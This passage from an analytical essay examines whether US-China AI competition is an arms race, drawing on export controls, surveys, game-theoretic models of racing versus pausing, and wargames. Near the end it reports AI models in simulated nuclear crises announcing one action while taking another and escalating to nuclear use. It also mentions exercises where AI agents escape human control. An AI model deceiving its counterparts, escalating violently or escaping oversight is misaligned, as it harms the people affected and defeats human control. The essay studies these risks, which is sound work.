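On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model in a data centre abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or an app. Technology already public would be exempt, and the draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and that most AI technology could still be exported freely, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid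 US rivalry*. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The draft would let the Chinese government decide which Chinese models foreigners may run themselves. China and the United States now both treat AI as something to ration, and the US government has used export controls to make an American company withdraw models it had already released. But China's broad exemptions for open technology would leave its developers' main way of reaching foreign users largely intact.

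The timing of retaliation is clearest in these trade measures. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China restricted exports of the kind of recommendation software the app uses. In 2023, after the first chip controls, it limited exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its blacklist to companies half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and both governments suspended their new measures for a year. In November 2026, American officials prepared for another Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

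Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this cycle a "snowball effect". Richardson's equations help explain it. An export control is meant to raise the rival's burden, b, making a buildup more expensive, but it can also raise the rival's grievance, h. In the example above, B was adding 24 a year. If controls raised its burden from 0.4 to 0.6, B would add only 8. If resentment also raised its grievance from 6 to 24, B would add 26, more than before the controls. Nobody has measured these effects for China, so the model can't be used to determine whether American controls have slowed China's AI or sped it up.

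This evidence meets the reaction part of the test. Governments, not companies, made these decisions, and each government can explain its own as a response to the other's. But they were mostly restricting each other's supplies, which is closer to economic warfare than to an arms race. The main resulting build-up is China's effort to make its own chips.

### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues that US-linked people and organisations have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion with approval, and Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, sets out much of the evidence. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build AI as capable as people, and asked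 for billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that regulating American companies would help Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill requiring safety tests said it would let China take the lead, and in 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI plan.

China's conduct is the stronger part of the case. Its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's chips in one place, as a state project to build superintelligence would require. Chinese planners compare AI to electricity or the steam engine, which benefit a country when people use them widely. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to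 human-level AI, and think that reaching it will require AI that learns about the physical world through a body.

Triolo argues that American officials first worried about anyone misusing powerful AI, then came to focus almost entirely on China. He describes the leading Chinese developers as civilian companies with little or no link to the armed forces. But Chinese military tenders have mentioned DeepSeek's models, so military use remains possible.

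The stated goals of Chinese companies and leaders are evidence that the race is real. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build human-level AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Transformer replies that these companies invest only a fraction of what Western companies do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a company can be short of money and chips and still be racing. China's leaders have wanted a world-leading AI industry since 2017, and in April 2025 Xi called for mobilising the whole nation behind self-reliance in AI.

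A claim can be true even if the people making it have a motive to exaggerate. American companies gain from talk of a Chinese threat, and AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes such talk as a critical asset that wins them government patronage. But they would have the same incentive to talk about the threat if it were real. Many critics also have an interest in the debate, because they want regulation that the race story makes harder to pass.

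The public evidence favours Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrow claim that Beijing is not visibly running a crash programme for superintelligence, but it does not support the wider claim that there is no contest. China wants to lead in AI, fears depending on American technology and is spending heavily to avoid it. Werner warned in 2024 that the story of a race could also become self-fulfilling, because talk of permanent American dominance gives Chinese leaders a reason to do whatever it takes to catch up. A Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the American plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

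### Companies, states and the term "arms race"

Much of the racing is between companies in the same country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and engineers. In May 2024 ByteDance and Alibaba began a price war in China, and Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%. Two months later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of spending too little on AI was dramatically greater than the risk of spending too much. Google would probably have faced this commercial decision even if China had no AI industry.

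Companies and officials can present commercial or domestic choices as answers to a foreign rival. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. His adviser David Sacks later said that R1 proved the decision right, but months before R1 existed, Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order. Someone who looked only at the dates and speeches could mistake the revocation for a reaction to China.

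Most scholars avoid calling the whole contest an arms race. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, they tend to prefer "technology race", because AI is a general tool with uses across the economy. They accept that this race can include an arms race in military AI. Chatham House separates three contests: building the most capable models, spreading AI through the economy, and finding new uses for it. China is better placed in the last two, which may be why so much of its planning concerns adoption.

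The drone war in Ukraine is an arms race by Richardson's standard. The American and Chinese governments are reacting to each other over chips and export controls, and China is building up its chip industry partly as a result. Frontier models come mainly from commercial competition, which governments encourage and sometimes use for their own purposes. This mix of government rivalry and commercial competition could quickly turn into an arms race, because the companies have already built most of what a government would need.

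### What researchers and the public think

Surveys can show whether people want states to race, but not whether states are racing. In the table, the survey of researchers comes from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, polled Americans together. The polling company YouGov ran one survey for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, and another for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. The Center for Long-term AI, led by the Chinese scientist Yi Zeng, ran the survey in China.

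| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers worldwide, 2023 | What speed of AI progress over five years would make them most optimistic for humanity | 35% slower, 27% the current speed, 38% faster |
| About 1,000 Americans, 2024 (AI Policy Institute) | A "careful controlled approach", or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach |
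| 3,128 Americans, 2025 (Gallup) | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
| 2,344 Britons, 2025 (ControlAI) | A ban on developing AI smarter than people | 60% in favour |
| 566 people in China, 2023 (Center for Long-term AI) | A six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4 | 27% in favour |

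Researchers were almost evenly divided on speed, but many of them took loss of control seriously. Their median answer to AI Impacts was a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Rendall and colleagues note that 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about the subject may have been more willing to answer. The median forecast for AI that could outperform people at nearly all tasks was 2047, and many experts have since brought their estimates forward.

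The American results are weaker evidence of support for slowing down than they appear, partly because of the wording. The AI Policy Institute described the careful approach as one that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a person who feared China could choose it for that reason. In Gallup's survey, 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most Americans seem to want both safety rules and a lead, and neither question made them choose between the two.

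People in other countries are wary of both the United States and China. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Pew did not survey people in China.

The Chinese public appears much more optimistic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole. A 2019 Gallup poll that did not depend on internet users found a similar pattern, with 59% of people in China expecting AI to mostly help over the next 20 years and 9% expecting it to mostly harm.

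In Yi Zeng's survey, only about a quarter of participants supported a pause, but more than 90% wanted an ethics and safety framework for every large model. The survey is weak evidence of national opinion because its 566 participants were not a random sample of China's population. Chinese researchers may have expected powerful AI sooner than American researchers did. In a 2016 survey by the AI Impacts team, researchers who had been undergraduates in China gave a median of 28 years until machines could do every task better than people, compared with 76 years for those who had been undergraduates in the United States. Only 352 researchers worldwide answered that survey, and it was conducted years before ChatGPT was released.

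People in China may also hide their views from pollsters. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly. When the researchers used a method that concealed individual answers, support fell to between 50% and 70%. A question about AI products is less sensitive, but enthusiasm for AI is official policy, so some respondents may exaggerate theirs.

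None of the Chinese surveys described here included questions about fear of the United States, or about slowing down if Americans did the same. The American polls also lacked the matching question about China. Someone who would accept a slowdown only if both countries took part could have given almost any answer to the questions in the table.

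## Formal models: when states race and when they hold back

Formal models address what a state should do if its rival might slow down too, a question missing from those surveys. The modeller gives each state a few choices, assigns a number to every outcome, and works out what happens if each state does what is best for itself. The answer is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no state can gain by changing only its own.

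### Cutting corners to win

Most later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

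Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, and that enmity is 1. If the leader takes full precautions, the second team can overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.8. The second team then has almost an 80% chance of a success worth 1, instead of a defeat worth 0. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2, the level at which the second team could not win even by dropping every precaution. The winner then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the leader could keep its safety at 0.8.

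The table applies the model's formulas to different levels of knowledge. A maximum capability of 2 means that capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
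| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With two teams and a maximum capability of 2, the danger usually rises as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to cut corners, because it may be about to win anyway. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When all capabilities are public, even two strong teams cut corners if their capabilities are close. But when cutting corners matters more to who wins and the teams are less hostile, publishing capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

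This complicates arms control, which depends on each side knowing what the other is doing. But the teams in the model have no way to agree to stop, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

### Luck and laggards

In that model the highest score always wins. Real research also involves luck, and *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds it. The paper calls a race decisive if a small lead is enough to win it. In its formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 20.

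Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. If developers can predict how much a larger training run will improve a model, a small lead in compute becomes more decisive, and openness may do more harm.

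Their historical cases are suggestive but weak as tests. In the late 1950s, American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and quickly built up their own. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness might have calmed that race, but the launch of Sputnik in 1957, which everyone could see, started one. The cases fit the model partly because the modellers chose them to illustrate it. The danger from the missiles also came more from their number than from careless engineering.

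Another finding is that carelessness spreads from states that fear a disaster less to states that fear it more. A cautious state takes fewer precautions against a reckless rival than it would against another cautious state.

Both models treat the race as a single contest. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let states deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is behind waits if it is very weak or only moderately hostile, but deploys early if it is very hostile and not far behind. If that hostile state catches up, the shared risk falls, because it can then hope to win without deploying early. This conflicts with the simpler model, in which a tie is the most dangerous position. If the 2022 result is right and hostility is high, export controls that hold China a few months behind could be riskier than either parity or a very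 large American lead.

Safety research can also backfire. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, and both states refuse to deploy it. If researchers cut that chance to 20% and the states then deploy the system, the risk to the world rises from zero to 20%. Research that cut the chance to 1% would probably still be worthwhile. Where states are already deploying their riskiest systems, any reduction in risk helps.

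### When the shared cost exceeds the prize

Corner-cutting models start with states already racing. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, asked when two states would choose to race. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

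Each state develops AGI at a steady pace or accelerates. The first to finish gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the steady state finishes first with a lower probability, x. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, c, for the added danger. A state that accelerates alone therefore gains

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

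and pays c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is a trust problem.

For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 60 = 18. The table gives one state's payoffs for two shared costs, one below 18 and one above.

| Shared cost | The state's choice | Rival stays steady | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Steady | 70 | 42 |
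| | Accelerate | 78 | 60 |
| 30 | Steady | 70 | 22 |
| | Accelerate | 58 | 40 |

When the shared cost is 10, a state does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. When the cost is 30, it does best by copying its rival. If the rival accelerates, the state bears the cost whether or not it accelerates too, so the cost gives it no reason to hold back. Accelerating is then 18 better at either cost (60 against 42 when the cost is 10, and 40 against 22 when it is 30).

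Abraham and colleagues also modelled a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any round and the states earn something from their AI in the meantime. They conclude that restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that steady development pays better in the interim. It seems at least as likely that accelerating pays better, since customers pay more for more capable models. Suppose the shared cost is 30 and accelerating alone earns an extra 5 in each round before AGI arrives. By their formula, steady development is stable if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 10%, because the catastrophe is then too distant to outweigh the extra earnings from accelerating.

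Katzke and Futerman (2024) arrive at the trust problem by argument rather than with a formal model. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that, on those assumptions, a race could lead to war between great powers, loss of control and the undermining of liberal democracy, so a state that wants to survive should prefer joint restraint. But an official could accept this reasoning and still race if loss of control seemed very unlikely. Root (2026) presents a later RAND model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. It adds risks that accumulate as the race goes on, and Root found that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

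### Four strategic situations

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that self-interest could lead to a moratorium. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1. The loser's payoff depends on the winner's advantage and ranges from nothing to almost as much as the winner's. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which reduces each state's payoff by C. A state that wins while pausing does not run this risk. The two states end up in one of four situations, depending on C and on how far ahead one of them is.

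| Situation | Stable outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The danger outweighs anything racing could gain |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each does best by copying the other |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader will probably win anyway, but the laggard needs the extra speed |
| Preemption | Both race | Each gains more from speed than it loses from the added danger |

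The formulas that Roussel and colleagues derive show how large C must be. For two equal states, the thresholds are as follows.

| Loser keeps | A lone racer's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Nothing | 68% | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 82% | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

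As in the corner-cutting models, restraint becomes easier if luck matters more or losing is less harmful. Roussel and colleagues describe the luck term as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their equations one of the two states always wins, so the term measures how much speed and skill affect the result.

Subversion occurs only when one state has a clear lead. Suppose the loser keeps nothing and one state would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6 both pause, whereas equally matched states both pause only above 8.9. A large lead can therefore help a moratorium if both governments fear catastrophe enough, but it leaves a dangerous range of C in which only the leader pauses.

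Pausing in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a full stop, because a pausing state can still win. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, a state whose rival was racing would always do better to race too. Safe Harmony and Subversion would then disappear, leaving only Trust and Preemption.

### Why a shared catastrophe can cancel out

A larger catastrophe does nothing to deter a state from deploying AGI, according to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan models the end of a race, when two equal rivals could each deploy a system. The leader, which deploys first, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise, both states lose D:

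leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. A state wants to lead once V is greater than

I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

however large D is.

Suppose the system has an 85% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, the follower gets nothing, and each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe. Each state prefers to deploy first if V is above about 12, but deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above about 47. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". If V is 30, the leader expects to lose 14.5 and the follower 30, so both rush to lead. If each state would lose 400 in a catastrophe, the region extends from about 12 to about 82.

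Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state can avoid nuclear catastrophe by not striking first, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the deterrent. But a state that holds back from deploying AGI is still exposed to its rival's system.

The cancellation also requires both states to be equally careful. If a state believes that its own system has an 85% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, a catastrophic loss of 200 adds 10 to the value of going first. That covers the whole cost of deployment in the example, so the state would deploy a system of any value. Tan calls this the saviour's trap, and it gets worse as people fear disaster more. Conversely, a state that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to let the rival go first.

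Tan proposes making the leader liable for an unsafe system, or guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. The liability would have to be twice each state's loss from a catastrophe, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much as collateral. In the example above, the follower's share would have to be about 43%. States could agree to that in a treaty, but a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to hand over the share, and the loser would know this in advance.

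### How both results can be right

A simplified example with two equal states shows how far the two arguments conflict. A safe win is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If either state races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses C. If only one state races, it always wins. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning.

| The state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
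| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival races, the state faces an expected loss of 0.15C whatever it does, so racing is better by 0.425 however large C is. This is Tan's result. If the rival pauses, the state can avoid the danger by pausing too. Pausing is then better when 0.5 exceeds 0.85 − 0.15C, which means C must be above about 2.33. Roussel and colleagues, and Abraham and colleagues, rely on this result. If the loser keeps 0.3 instead of nothing, the threshold falls to about 1.33, because a shared pause is then worth 0.65.

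The disagreement is therefore about what a state expects its rival to do. Tan says as much, describing the RAND model as one of the choice before a race begins and his own as one of a race already under way. Real governments are rarely certain either way. A state should pause if it thinks the probability that its rival will also pause is higher than

0.425 ÷ (0.15C + 0.075)

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Confidence needed if the loser keeps nothing | Confidence needed if the loser keeps 0.3 |
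|---|---|---|
| 2 | No confidence is enough | 75% |
| 4 | 63% | 43% |
| 10 | 27% | 19% |
| 20 | 14% | 10% |

The size of the catastrophe cancels out exactly, as Tan describes, only when a government is certain what its rival will do, and it matters again once the government has some doubt. A government that expects disaster to be 20 times as bad as victory is good should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

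It also fails if each racer adds to the danger. Suppose one racer creates a 15% risk but two, by hurrying each other, create a 25% risk. If the rival races, pausing now has a payoff of −0.15C and racing has a payoff of 0.375 − 0.25C, so the state does better to pause once C is above 3.75. This assumption seems more realistic than a fixed risk, since competitors in all the corner-cutting models cut corners in response to each other. The RAND paper lists it among the changes that could alter its results.

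The result also depends heavily on what a joint pause is worth. In the example, the two states share an even chance of a safe win later. The 2026 LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes instead that a pause preserves the status quo. For a pause to be stable under that assumption, a catastrophe has to be about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good if the risk is 15%, and nine times as bad if the risk is 10%. The post calls nine conservative because human extinction would be so much worse than a lost race. A reader replied that a leader who hoped superintelligence would greatly extend human life might value winning just as highly.

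### Testing the assumptions

The models all treat each state as one player with one set of aims, but American policy comes from a president with a four-year term, a divided Congress and several companies. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it may give less weight than a government would to a catastrophe that costs far more than that. The companies also compete with each other, so a government that wanted a pause might still have to impose it on them. Adding states usually makes things worse, as it did with five teams in the first model. A state could also sabotage its rival's project, but none of these models includes that option.

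Nobody knows the payoffs either. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% risk on surveys, including the AI Impacts one, in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Those answers are also consistent with many other risk figures, and the figure chosen changes the model's result. In the simplified example, where the loser keeps nothing, the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable is 9 if the risk is 5%, 4 if it is 10%, and 0.67 if it is 30%.

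States can also disagree about the cost. If one government puts C at 10 and the other puts it at 1, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will race too. Persuading only Washington or only Beijing that AI is dangerous would therefore not be enough to prevent a race.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They point to a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, Joe Biden's order on AI safety, the international summit at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates Trump's return to office, when he revoked Biden's order. Polls and open letters show that many people are worried, but C in the model depends on the views of those who would order a pause.

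AI may bring its advantages in many small steps rather than at a single finish line, which is easier to model. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones for several years. If that continued up to superintelligence, the winner's advantage would be small and a pause would be easier to sustain. If the first superintelligence could quickly improve itself or disable its rivals, winner-takes-all models would be more accurate. Most of these models end too early to include the possibility that the loser also builds its own system, which would create a second risk of losing control.

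The assumption that safety work slows development is only partly right. Training an AI model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell. A hasty developer may also cause an accident, and the public backlash could slow its work. In the RAND model, if accelerating didn't improve a state's chance of finishing first, x would be 0.5 and the gain from accelerating alone would be zero. But some precautions do take time. A company that spends three months testing a finished AI model gives its rivals that time to catch up. The formal models fit this final testing stage best.

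### Observations that would favour one model over another

The clearest way to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a trust problem would be for one state to pause AI development in a way its rival could verify. If the rival also paused, without new penalties or rewards, that would be strong evidence of a trust problem. If the rival sped up, it would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, or it might not have believed the pause. No leading AI power has tried this. In a smaller test, one government could require longer safety testing before release, announce the requirement, and watch whether the other did the same.

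A serious accident would help test Tan's argument. Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance through liability rules. Under the other models, an accident could be enough to slow the race if it pushed both governments' estimate of C over the threshold and each expected the other to respond. The accidents of 2026 led to the White House accord on monitoring, but Trump refused to slow down. That fits Tan's prediction, but it also fits a model in which officials still think a catastrophe is unlikely or would do little harm. A better test would be an accident after which officials in both countries said they feared losing control more than losing the race. If they kept racing anyway, Tan's model would look stronger.

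Officials' private comments about a rival's safety standards would also be informative. A government in the saviour's trap would cite the danger of AI as a reason to hurry, and would hurry more after an accident in the rival country.

The corner-cutting models are easier to test with ordinary data. Researchers could record how long each company tests a frontier model before release and the gap between it and its closest rival at the time. If testing is shortest when two companies are level, that supports the original model by Armstrong and colleagues. If the company slightly behind cuts its testing most and restores it after catching up, that supports the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Neither pattern would settle how states behave, because a state may fear for its survival if it loses a race, not just the loss of customers that a company faces.

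## Simulations: how people and AI models behave in a crisis or race

Anyone building a formal model has to assume how much each state values winning and fears catastrophe. In a simulation, people or AI models make those judgements themselves.

### People playing governments and AI companies

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build radically transformative AI. Its designers began with free-form exercises in 2018 and gave it stricter rules in 2019. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They invest in research, negotiate and act against one another, and facilitators decide the results.

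Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years described several recurring patterns. Races made the simulated world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them, and poor cybersecurity could make a team lose its lead. Good endings nearly always required competitors to coordinate. These are the facilitators' impressions rather than measured rates, and the facilitators also decided what happened when a team took risks. If they believed races were dangerous, races in the games would tend to turn out badly. The games are better evidence of how people bargain, because the players did the bargaining themselves.

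RAND runs a larger series of exercises, in which it says players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run if each lasts two hours.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario closest to an arms race. In it, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

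Players' recommendations depended on how large they thought the winner's advantage would be and how dangerous they thought the technology was. Those who expected AGI to favour whoever built it first wanted an aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's usual procedures. They also considered more seriously measures that could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an entente with China. The same two factors distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust problem in the formal models, so those models seem to use the right variables.

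Nobody played China, so the sessions could end only in advice to an American president, not in a war or an agreement. The script also decided in advance whether Beijing is running a crash programme, which analysts disagree about. Players did question the Chinese timeline and the American company's claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

RAND's other exercises focus on different dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of an exercise in which the attackers are AI agents that have escaped human control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises on AI and biological threats, with 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest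 and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers while criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Players can only respond to the crisis they are given, so designers who want to know whether officials would race or cooperate have to write a scenario that allows both.

### Experts and AI models in the same wargame

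In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared AI models with human players in the same crisis game. They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had OpenAI's models simulate teams of players. The models chose much of the same broad strategy as the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to those choices, which is a serious flaw if models are to stand in for real leaders.

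The game had no nuclear options. In another 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI models run fictional nations that had such options. Most of the models escalated, and some built up arms in response to each other, which in rare cases led to the use of nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear crises between AI models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers, one with better technology and more warheads, the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both leaders moved at the same time. In each turn, a model:

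1. assessed the situation, its rival's honesty and its own judgement;
2. predicted the rival's next action;
3. announced what it intended to do;
4. chose what it would really do, which could differ from the announcement.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Any action at the nuclear level carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that made it more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

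In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side crossed the line that Payne counts as using a tactical nuclear weapon. Two of the steps above that line are only threats to destroy cities, so actual use may have been slightly less common. The table gives the share of games in which each model crossed the line, and its wins against the other two models.

| Model | Crossed the nuclear line | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
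|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | Never | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | Once, by choice | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | Twice, by accident | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender, even when it was losing. Payne describes this as a refusal to accommodate or withdraw. That is slightly too strong, because in 45 choices (6.9%) a model returned its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which most people would call a withdrawal. But no model proposed a ceasefire or gave up ground it had held at the start.

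The scoring helps explain why. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless its rival conceded even more. A threat to destroy cities had its full effect only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides launched an all-out attack in the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. The models received the results of each turn but not the scoring formula.

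GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it announced restraint and kept to it, and its rivals learned they could pressure it. With a deadline, it escalated sharply near the end and won most of its games. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. That seems right, but the deadline may not have caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines were also described in more alarming terms. In one of them, the models were told that the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant annihilation. Gemini's deliberate all-out war happened in that scenario, so it did roughly what the instructions recommended.

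Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. The outcome also depended heavily on which models played each other. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings, while a game between two copies of Claude ended after seven.

Payne's rates would poorly predict what human leaders do. The United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Cuba in 1962, China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999. If each crisis had carried a 95% chance of nuclear use, the chance of all three passing without it would have been about one in 8,000. People would have survived a limited nuclear strike and recorded it, which weakens Payne's suggestion that past crises may look safer than they were because we can only observe those that ended without nuclear use.

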